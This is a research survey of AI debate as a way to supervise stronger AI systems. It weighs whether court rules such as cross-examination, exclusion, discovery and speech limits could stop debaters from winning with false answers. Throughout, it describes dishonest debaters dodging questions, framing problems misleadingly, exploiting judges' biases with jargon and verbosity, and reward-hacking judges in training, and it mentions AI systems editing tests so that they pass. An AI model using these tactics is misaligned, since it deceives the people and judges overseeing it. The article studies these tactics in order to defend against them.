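# Courtroom procedural rules as safeguards for AI debate

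## What is AI debate, and why look to courts for its rules?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people in charge of them. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides which is right. A developer can take the verdict as the answer or use it as a reward when training the debaters. Debate resembles a trial in a common-law country, where opposing lawyers argue before jurors who know less about the case than they do. Researchers have therefore asked whether the rules courts impose on lawyers could also make it harder for a debater to win with a wrong answer.

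### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers shape modern AI systems largely through ratings. A person, or a model standing in for one, rates a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more frequent. This works only as far as the rater can tell good work from bad. A programmer may see every test pass without noticing that the AI system edited the tests. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), AI systems often find cheats of this kind when a training environment is even slightly misconfigured. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as how to give AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

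Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They began by observing that people can supervise some tasks by demonstration, such as labelling an image, and others only by recognising success, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, a person may miss a flaw in a finished answer. A second AI system could point it out, but the alleged flaw may be spurious, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until the disagreement comes down to something the person can judge.

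In their game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears a full comparison of the two places, because the debaters, who know all the considerations, pick out the one that decides the choice.

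AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and his co-authors that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The researchers considered whether it holds to be an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting.

They also gave a mathematical reason to think that a short exchange can settle a very large question. They modeled the judge as a quick procedure H that answers a question q with true or false. Alone, the judge can answer only the questions that H(q) settles directly. If one AI system may offer evidence x, the judge can confirm any claim of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is some x that convinces H". If an opponent may then reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of rounds can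 grow polynomially with the size of the question, then under perfect play the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with any amount of time and memory that also grows polynomially.

For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below one billion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob identifies that half. Alice then splits it the same way, and after about thirty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The proof assumes flawless debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes at the last step, and Irving and colleagues described such results as only analogies.

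Their one experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. It identified handwritten digits correctly 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. Then two programs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one announced in advance. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the dishonest program could choose any of the nine false digits.

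### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy to test whether having an opposing expert helps the judge. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of the ordinary training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model may learn merely to sound truthful. In their experiment, the experts had read a story that the judges had not. Human judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

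Consultancy also resembles everyday use of AI models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the judge's position.

A consultant who must defend a falsehood in half of all sessions is, however, a fairly easy baseline to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore lets the single expert argue for its own answer. In its version of debate, a proposer offers a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. On programming problems and abstract visual puzzles, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. So debate can help even when the consultant is not handicapped, but it does not do so reliably.

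### A verdict as an answer, a verdict as a reward

People can hold a single debate to help someone decide one question, in which case a judge's error affects only that decision. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this use with debaters untrained in debate, who argued about little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Judges in a consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed, and some got worse.

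The 2018 proposal was instead to use debate during training. The verdicts supply the reward, and the finished system can answer questions without a debate. The judge's mistakes matter far more in this setting. If a debater happens on a phrase, a format or a plausible false step that sways the judge, it earns a higher reward, and training makes that move more common, whether or not anything in the system resembles an intention to deceive. Over many thousands of debates, this amounts to a search for the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues call this exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking".

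The digit experiment shows a trace of this. The two programs could test every move against the judge, an image classifier, before making it. The judge's errors were scattered when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies clustered on eights and nines, where it was easiest to fool.

A judge's good average accuracy offers little protection against trained debaters. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a judge who is wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people normally meet. Debaters can steer their arguments so that most of the questions reaching the judge come from that fraction. Buhl and colleagues therefore list reliable human input on the questions people actually end up judging as one of the assumptions that a safety argument based on debate still needs.

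The best evidence on training so far is mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the solver had no opponent, its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as discerning as before, and accuracy peaked at roughly 75% and then held, compared with a peak of 73% without a critic. Yet the researchers think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the players are restricted. That would mean debate needs rules, and which ones is still an open question.

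### A trial in outline

England developed the common-law trial, and the United States and many other countries inherited it. Its two partisan sides are the prosecution and the defendant in a criminal case, and the claimant and the defendant in a civil case. Each side normally has a lawyer whose job is to win within the rules. The court does not investigate the case itself. A fact-finder, either a jury of ordinary citizens or a judge sitting alone, decides what happened.

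In a jury trial, the judge decides questions of law, controls what the jurors hear, and can exclude evidence before they see it. The basic AI debate protocol has no such separate role, so the judge who picks the winner reads everything.

A court case follows a fairly fixed order. Before the trial, the sides disclose evidence to each other, and either may ask the trial judge to exclude particular items. The trial opens with a statement from each side, though the defence may sometimes give its statement later. The prosecution or claimant, who usually has to prove the case, calls witnesses first. Its lawyer questions each witness, the opposing lawyer cross-examines, and the first lawyer may then ask more questions to address points raised in cross-examination. The defence may then present its own witnesses in the same way. After both sides make closing arguments, the trial judge instructs the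 jurors on the law, including how sure they must be, and the jurors withdraw to reach a verdict.

### The case for borrowing, and some doubts

Irving and colleagues compared debate with legal argument themselves, beginning with the differences. A lawyer must argue for the client, whereas debaters in the 2018 game choose their own answers and may agree. No debater is rewarded simply for defending a falsehood. The researchers still called legal argument a useful analogy, because experts in court explain technical matters to jurors who don't know the field. They thought that knowing when such arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates.

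The first of those differences has since narrowed. Michael et al. and Carro et al. both assigned each debater a side, much as a client assigns one to a lawyer. Kenton et al. trained a critic, and one version of its instructions required it to present the strongest evidence against the solution, whatever the solution's merits.

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, made the fuller case in 2020. Courts are among the few places where people hold debates with high stakes, up to long prison terms and millions of dollars in liability. Parliaments and election campaigns also hold high-stakes debates, but they put fewer limits on speakers and are less concerned with finding the truth. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is normally admitted, and evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Most of the law of evidence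 consists of exceptions to this principle, many of which exist because fact-finders are fallible. Rule 403, for example, lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Narrower rules restrict using a person's character to prove how that person acted on some occasion, using statements made out of court, and attacking a witness over past crimes or religious belief.

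O'Keefe concluded that courts have identified, through long experience, kinds of argument that tend to mislead people, and that designers of debates should watch for the same kinds. He suggested that developers could train debaters not to make such arguments, or that a mediator could remove them before the judge sees the debate. Both approaches require someone to recognise misleading arguments, which is part of what the judge finds difficult. If the mediator is a model, debaters may also learn during training which misleading arguments it fails to catch.

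A published reply objected that the rules of evidence may have evolved to serve the purposes of the legal system, whose connection with truth is complicated, and that the people who changed them may have been mistaken about which evidence leads to wrong decisions. O'Keefe answered that truth is the stated aim of these rules and explains most of the exceptions. The legal system pursues its other aims mainly by other means. Time limits on lawsuits bring finality, and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. Some rules of evidence do sacrifice truth, such as the privilege that protects what a client tells a lawyer, but courts interpret them narrowly for that reason.

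This answers only half of the objection. Rule-makers can aim at truth and still guess wrong about what misleads a jury, and only experiments can show whether they did. Another commentator, who liked the idea, added that rules made for deciding guilt or innocence may not work for other questions. They also may not work when the judge is a language model, which may not have the same weaknesses as a juror.

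Michael and colleagues asked which faults of adversarial justice an AI debate would inherit. Critics of the courts say that the more skilful lawyer has an advantage, and that American prosecutors have more money than the defence and better access to the police, forensic laboratories and the crime scene. Lawyers can also withhold evidence to surprise an opponent, and trials take so long that many defendants accept a plea bargain instead. Michael and colleagues think AI could fix some of these problems. The same model can argue both sides, which removes differences in skill and access to information, and a long debate between machines is much more practical than a long trial.

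A debate can still be unfair when the debaters are equally skilled. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, but in early runs with no length limit, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. Using identical debaters removes the advantage of having a better lawyer, but a particular judge may still prefer one side or style.

Many countries avoid partisan advocacy in another way. In an inquisitorial system a neutral magistrate directs the investigation and presents the evidence. Michael and colleagues explain why AI developers cannot simply copy it: an AI magistrate would need training that directly rewards the search for truth, and the lack of such a reward is the reason for turning to debate in the first place. That leaves the rules with which common-law courts restrain partisans. Six of them have a fairly clear counterpart in a debate protocol:

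- Cross-examination: one side questions the other side's witness, or the opposing debater.
- Exclusion: the trial judge keeps out relevant material that is likely to mislead more than it informs.
- Burdens and standards of proof: the law fixes which side loses if the fact-finder remains unconvinced, and how sure the fact-finder must be.
- Discovery: each side hands over relevant evidence to the other before the trial.
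- Limits on speech: the court controls how long each side may speak, in what order, and who may reply.
- Juries: a group decides the facts in place of one person.

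## How do debaters win with a wrong answer?

A debater defending a wrong answer has to keep the judge from finding the flaw in their argument, or make the judge give it too little weight. Court rules are worth borrowing only if they address the ways debaters do this. The evidence so far comes from debates between people, AI-written debates with human judges, and legal arguments presented to AI judges.

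### Dodging and framing in OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people standing in for AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reasoned that rules that make human experts answer laypeople honestly might also work on AI systems.

The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces the same weight of water that it melts into.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

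In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free text. Judges could not reliably tell who was right, even when they were clever and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on the task.

Dishonest debaters often escaped by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them or complaining that they were too vague. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "varying" meant, then asked the honest debater a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating slightly different versions of their most compelling point.

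This undermines the main theoretical argument for debate, which assumes that an honest debater can force the exchange down to the faulty step. In the prime-counting example from the previous section, Alice loses because she has to keep splitting the half in which her count is false. If she can talk about the other half, Bob gains little from knowing where she went wrong.

Some dishonest debaters took control of how the judge thought about the problem. They broke it down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer, so the honest debater had no false statement to point to. Barnes and colleagues thought that honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking a compelling but wrong framework than when they presented their own case.

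The team responded by having both debaters write at the same time, present their own case and attack the other's. The rules also narrowed each debate to one disputed claim. These changes exposed two further problems. First, dishonest debaters could reinterpret vague wording to suit themselves. The team countered this with a form of cross-examination. Second, they could offer arguments too large for anyone to check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) later took up this second problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a new protocol intended to solve it.

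These findings are the team's impressions of its own debates. The team gave up statistical comparisons early on to revise the rules faster. The work therefore shows that evasion and framing can defeat capable judges, but not how often they do.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rhetoric in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models argue about who was responsible in four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers had most often suspected. Both debaters had the whole story and were told not to invent facts, while the judges had not read it. Each debate consisted of two openings that set out facts, two arguments and two rebuttals.

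For every story, the researchers produced one plain debate and sixteen in which they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They used four manipulations:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to the facts from its opening, because people tend to give too much weight to what they hear first.
- Fallacies: the debater relies on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
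- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical language.
- Verbosity: the debater speaks at greater length and adds a second supporting reason.

The researchers applied each manipulation to the side with the correct answer in some debates and to the side with the wrong answer in others, which separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 debates and earned a small bonus if their verdict was correct.

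On average, verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated shifts were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. None of these was statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people saw each manipulation, and the data do not show that any one works better than another.

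The researchers also used six language models to select the manipulated debates before showing them to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. Unselected debates would probably have swayed people less. But debate training also selects for whatever sways the judge, on a far larger scale, so a judge in training might well face debates more like the selected ones.

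The manipulations seem to have helped the second speaker catch up, with no visible benefit to the first. The first speaker won 71% of the plain debates, 67% of those where the researchers manipulated the first speaker's side, and 50% of those where they manipulated the second speaker's. The 8.6-point average is half the gap between 67 and 50, so it doesn't show this difference between the speakers. However, only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the 71% is uncertain.

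Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the honest side always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from two stories being harder than the others.

Some of the shift may also be justified. The verbose debaters gave an extra reason that was relevant to the case, and a sensible judge might give it some weight. Jargon is a cleaner test because the researchers changed the wording and kept the evidence the same.

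Judges were right only about half the time, with or without manipulation. That is far below the 84% in Michael and colleagues' debates, perhaps partly because Liu and colleagues chose such a plausible innocent suspect. In one story, the thief's pointed heels left marks in a thick carpet, while an innocent colonel had pockets large enough to hide the stolen necklace. The researchers lengthened the argument against the colonel in that debate, and one participant voted against him because the pockets seemed to offer a better opportunity than the carpet marks.

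Judges were also poor at noticing manipulation. Of those who saw a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who saw a debate without manipulation. Only 30% could say which side was manipulated. They voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But they answered the question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People who said they were familiar with a particular manipulation were no better at resisting it, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on warning judges about rhetoric.

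### How far a better advocate moves an AI judge

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked how much an AI judge's verdict depends on which model argues each side. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four language models served as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning, then decided the cases.

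Advocates were randomly assigned to sides, so each would win about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. Suttle and Lillis measured how far the results departed from an even split. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. If one advocate wins 75% of the contests, for example, persuadability is 0.25.

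Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of cases (71% in the paper's text), depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases against the weakest. A little of this is noise, because the formula counts departures from an even split in either direction. With about a hundred contests per pair, even a judge who tossed a coin would score around 0.04. But all twenty judges departed from an even split by more than chance would explain.

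These figures are not error rates, because senior judges had disagreed about every case and there was no agreed right answer to check a verdict against. A stronger advocate may also have won by making a better legal point, in which case the judge was right to be persuaded. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this when they set advocates against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

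Legal substance does not seem to fully explain the AI judges' rankings. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the AI judges did. But neither graduate put GPT-4o last, whereas the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may have been responding to features that the graduates did not value. The graduates' ratings are a weak standard, though, since the two agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

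A low persuadability score can also be a bad sign. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, yet it switched in 82% of trials when it heard only an argument against its initial view. It apparently scored low because it could not tell which of two competing arguments was stronger.

Suttle and Lillis came closer to measuring error by reversing the order of the parties and their arguments. If a case has a right answer and a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same arguments, at least one verdict must be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict in 11% of these trials, while GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did so in 58%.

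As judges, all four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more separate arguments, whereas Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. Debaters trained against either kind of judge could learn to exploit its preference.

### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

The order test also shows that judges err in different ways. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict often but chose the first party 51% of the time, so its errors look mostly random. A small Mistral model changed its verdict less often, in 35% of trials, but chose the first party only 35% of the time, so its errors are partly a systematic bias against the first party.

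For training, a judge who makes many random errors can be better than one who makes a few systematic ones. If a judge errs at random with probability e, an honest debater facing a dishonest one wins a share 1 − e of debates. As long as e is below one half, the honest debater wins more often on average, so training over many debates still favours the truth even if the judge is wrong 30% of the time. Another judge might be wrong only 5% of the time, but always when a false claim is phrased in technical language. A debater who discovers this can win every time. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out over training, and worry about claims that play on human biases or emotions.

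Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* analyses the problem more formally. It starts from an ideal procedure that would explore every argument and counterargument and consult a human judge at the end of every branch. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, and debate is a shortcut to the same answer. If the judge's errors are random, the procedure can correct for them by asking enough questions. But if the judge is systematically wrong about some kind of question, asking again gives the same wrong answer, so the procedure would have to reach its conclusion through different questions.

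Better debaters therefore cannot solve the problem by themselves. In a comment, Irving separated two requirements: the full procedure must give safe answers even when slightly disturbed, and debate training must reproduce that procedure. Systematic bias can make the procedure fail the first requirement even if training meets the second. Irving's example was safety research, which many organisations plan to automate under this kind of oversight even though people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight.

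Irving also proposed a partial remedy. Suppose people are wrong on at most 5% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The critic could be allowed to overrule the judge on up to 5% of questions, so the proposer would win only with an argument that holds up wherever the errors are. In theory this works for debaters with unlimited computing power. But the 5% limit holds only for a particular population of questions, and debaters can steer the judge to questions outside it. A commenter also objected that any single dispute may depend on only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the critic might be able to overrule every answer that matters and defeat true claims as well.

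### Which court rule addresses which problem

Debaters can also mislead by leaving things out. In the experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judge could not. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a similar set-up in which debaters support their claims with certified quotations. Certification stops a debater from inventing a passage, but the debater can still quote a real passage and omit the sentence that follows it. The opponent can supply the missing sentence only if it has the same text and notices the omission.

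Adding more judges may not help if they all share a weakness. Liu and colleagues used six AI judges from three companies. In one story, five of them identified the culprit after the plain debate, but all six chose the innocent suspect when the researchers rewrote the wrong side's case in jargon. This was the most extreme result in a set of debates already selected for moving AI judges, but it shows that models from different developers can fail together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the related problem that debate has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence, which may all be wrong for the same reason.

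Most of these problems seem to have a court rule aimed at them. Misleading framing is the hardest to match to a rule, because trials deal with it mainly by letting each side present its own full case.

| Problem | Evidence from debates | Candidate court rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Dishonest debaters ignored or deflected questions in the physics debates of Barnes and colleagues | Cross-examination, in which the witness has to answer |
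| Prejudicial rhetoric | Four manipulations together shifted verdicts by 8.6 points in the experiment of Liu and colleagues | Exclusion |
| Withheld evidence | Judges often see only the passages that debaters choose to quote | Discovery |
| Unrefutable complexity | Debaters could offer flawed arguments too large for their opponents to check | Burdens and standards of proof |
| Sheer length | Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every problem when it had no length limit | Limits on speech |
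| Shared blind spots | One argument rewritten in jargon misled all six AI judges | Juries, which help only if their members do not all make the same mistakes |

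## Are court rules made to find the truth, and how accurate are trials?

A court rule is a good candidate for AI debate if it helps the fact-finder reach the right answer. Many court rules have other purposes, and some are kept even though they are known to make verdicts less accurate. Even when a rule is meant to help find the truth, it is hard to tell whether it works, because courts seldom learn which verdicts were wrong.

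### Rules that aim at truth and rules that don't

Cross-examination is a rule of the first sort. Its defenders expect hostile questions to expose a witness who is lying or mistaken.

Some American legal rules and practices serve purposes other than finding the truth. A witness in a federal criminal trial can refuse to testify against their spouse, which protects marriages but can keep evidence from the court. Prosecutors generally cannot use a suspect's answers to police questioning in custody unless officers first explained the suspect's rights, even if the suspect truthfully confessed. Plea bargains save time and money, but nobody presents evidence in those proceedings. About 95% of US felony convictions come from negotiated guilty pleas, according to *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014). Prosecutors also generally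 cannot retry someone whom a jury has acquitted, even if new evidence proves guilt, because a case has to end at some point.

Protecting defendants can also make trials less accurate overall. In the 1970 case *In re Winship*, Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court defended proof beyond reasonable doubt, arguing that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go free. But a standard that frees five guilty defendants for every innocent one it saves increases the total number of errors. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) therefore distinguishes reducing false convictions from reducing errors overall. How a society should balance false convictions against false acquittals depends on values other than truth.

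Most of these purposes have no counterpart in AI debate. Debaters have no marriages to protect or liberty to lose, and a developer who wants to spend less on verdicts can set a budget. Developers may well consider one kind of error worse than another, for example if approving dangerous code does more harm than rejecting safe code, so standards of proof are worth considering. Otherwise, copying a rule that sacrifices accuracy would make debate less accurate without the benefit that justified the rule in court.

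Some rules serve two purposes. Excluding a confession that police obtained by threats protects suspects and keeps out statements that may well be false. Whatever lawmakers intended, finding out how often verdicts are right requires measurement.

### Agreement between judges and juries

Courts cannot detect wrongful convictions when they make them, because they would not convict a defendant they knew was innocent. Justice Antonin Scalia once put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross and colleagues point out that he divided known exonerations by all felony convictions, which counts every undiscovered mistake as a correct verdict.

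For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided cases that juries were deciding. In 3,576 trials from the 1950s, judge and jury agreed 78% of the time. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with about 300 trials from four American cities and found 75% agreement, ranging from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix. In both studies, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted in 19% of trials. The reverse happened in only 3% of the older trials and 6% of the newer ones.

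These figures don't show whether the judge or the jury was right when they disagreed, or whether both were right when they agreed. Some agreement would also occur by chance. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, left out trials with hung juries, which raises agreement to 80% in the older study and 77% in the newer one. He then calculated that judges and juries would still have agreed 62% of the time if they had convicted at the observed rates without regard to the individual case.

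Spencer also showed how to get from agreement to a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1))

With 77% agreement, p is about 87%, and with 80% it is about 89%. That would mean a wrong verdict in roughly one in eight or nine cases.

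The true accuracy is probably lower. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool both, and their shared mistake raises the accuracy estimate. The equation also has a second solution, in which judges and juries are right only 13% of the time. Nobody believes that, but the 77% agreement rate alone cannot rule it out.

With stronger assumptions, and using ratings of how strong the evidence was, Spencer estimated that about 10% of the convictions in the newer study were wrong, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The four courts were not a representative sample, so the estimate does not apply to the United States as a whole. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical answers on a questionnaire and had no effect on whether anyone went to prison.

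### Exonerations from death row

Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because lawyers and courts re-examine them far more thoroughly than other convictions. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

Courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. This rate probably understates the errors, because the search for mistakes largely stops once a court reduces a death sentence to life imprisonment, as happens in many cases. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those who did.

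To correct for this, the researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study early. At each point after conviction, they calculated what share of the prisoners still under threat of execution were exonerated, then combined these shares over the years. If everyone had remained under threat, an estimated 4.1% would have been exonerated within 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

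The researchers consider this a low estimate of how many were innocent. Some innocent prisoners never prove their innocence. Courts also seem more willing to reduce a death sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, so prisoners who left death row were probably more likely to be innocent than those who stayed. But some exonerated prisoners may have been guilty. If 10% of them were, the estimate would fall to 3.7%.

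The 4.1% figure applies only to death sentences. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than they would a burglary, which could make wrongful convictions more common in murder cases, but no data settle the question. The method also doesn't count wrongful acquittals, so a court that acquitted everyone would appear to make no errors.

A more basic drawback of both methods is that they estimate the errors of a whole legal system, including its police, lawyers and rules of evidence. A developer choosing rules can't tell from a figure of 4% or 10% whether cross-examination, or any other single rule, made errors rarer.

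### Mock trials with a known answer

Experiments can isolate a rule's effect on accuracy if the researchers know what happened. Damaska proposed filming a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and listing every fact a careful viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would then testify at mock trials, questioned by a judge in some and by opposing lawyers in others. The researchers would compare each trial's findings with the list, and could plant a false witness to see how much one lie distorted them.

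Damaska proposed this design but reported no results. He limited it to facts such as the car's speed, because whether the driver was reckless depends on a legal standard as well as what happened. This limit makes the answers checkable but leaves out part of what real courts decide. Participants also know that nobody will be punished, and Damaska notes that people convict more readily in simulated trials than in real ones.

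Accuracy in a mock trial also depends on how hard the researchers made the case, so if participants are right 70% of the time, that doesn't mean real courts are. The useful result is the difference in accuracy between two groups who decide the same case under different rules.

### Do partisans find the truth better than neutral investigators?

The broadest comparison is between the adversarial procedure of common-law courts and the inquisitorial procedure of much of continental Europe, where a magistrate leads the inquiry. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that experimental subjects invariably preferred the adversarial procedure, whichever one they were used to at home. But people can prefer a procedure because it feels fair or gives them more control, even if it is no more accurate.

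In an early experiment in 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind asked students to decide whether a man in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence. The students heard 25 facts in his favour and 25 against him. Two people presented the facts in the adversarial version, one for each side, while one person presented all of them in the inquisitorial version. The researchers had led half the students to expect that the man was guilty, and those students were less likely to find him guilty in the adversarial version than in the inquisitorial one. The other students' verdicts did not differ significantly between the two versions.

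Damaska objected that the case had no right answer, so the students who resisted their bias may have been the ones who were wrong. He also thought the inquisitorial version lacked that procedure's defining feature, a judge who questions witnesses. In both versions the students listened to facts that the researchers apparently expected them to accept, which he compared to hearing closing arguments.

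His second objection matters less for AI debate, where the judge often does little more than read arguments. The experiment gives some reason to think that hearing each side from its own advocate helps a judge who starts with a bias. His first objection still stands, because reducing bias does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate.

The same group then studied the search for evidence in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). In the experiment, 104 law students acted as lawyers in a similar self-defence case. The students bought facts from the experimenter, at a price that rose with each purchase, and chose which to pass on to the judge. Some were partisans, who believed their pay depended partly on winning. Others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether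 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the evidence was running against them, about 26 on average compared with 20. They also reported almost nothing that hurt their own side, whereas neutral students reported roughly the mix they had found.

When two partisans faced each other and the evidence was evenly balanced, the judge still received a balanced set of facts. But when the evidence favoured one side by 75 to 25, the judge received a mix of about 64 to 36, whereas two neutral students would have kept it at 75 to 25.

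The averages roughly show that unequal effort was the main reason a one-sided case looked closer than it was. The partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them helpful, while the one with the stronger case bought 17, about 13 of them helpful. If both pass on only what helps them, the judge gets 13 facts for the stronger side and 7 for the weaker, a ratio of 65 to 35. If they had bought equal numbers, the same selective reporting would have left the ratio at 75 to 25.

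Lind and colleagues saw a benefit in this, because the first evidence found may be unrepresentative and a partisan who keeps looking can correct for that. But if the evidence is lopsided because one side is right, the extra searching makes that side's case look weaker than it is. The experiment cannot show which effect matters more, because it measured what evidence reached the judge, not whether a verdict was correct.

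In AI debate, the debater with the wrong answer will often have less evidence. If debaters can search a long document or run their own tests, the developer could give both the same search budget and require them to use it. The arithmetic above suggests this would remove much of the distortion, though the facts in a real dispute are not interchangeable.

When a partisan was paired with a neutral opponent, however, the evidence shifted towards the partisan's side by about 10 percentage points, whichever side the facts favoured. An even split became 60 to 40. The same bias could arise in protocols where a proposer argues to win while the critic tries to give a balanced assessment.

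### When the right side has a clue

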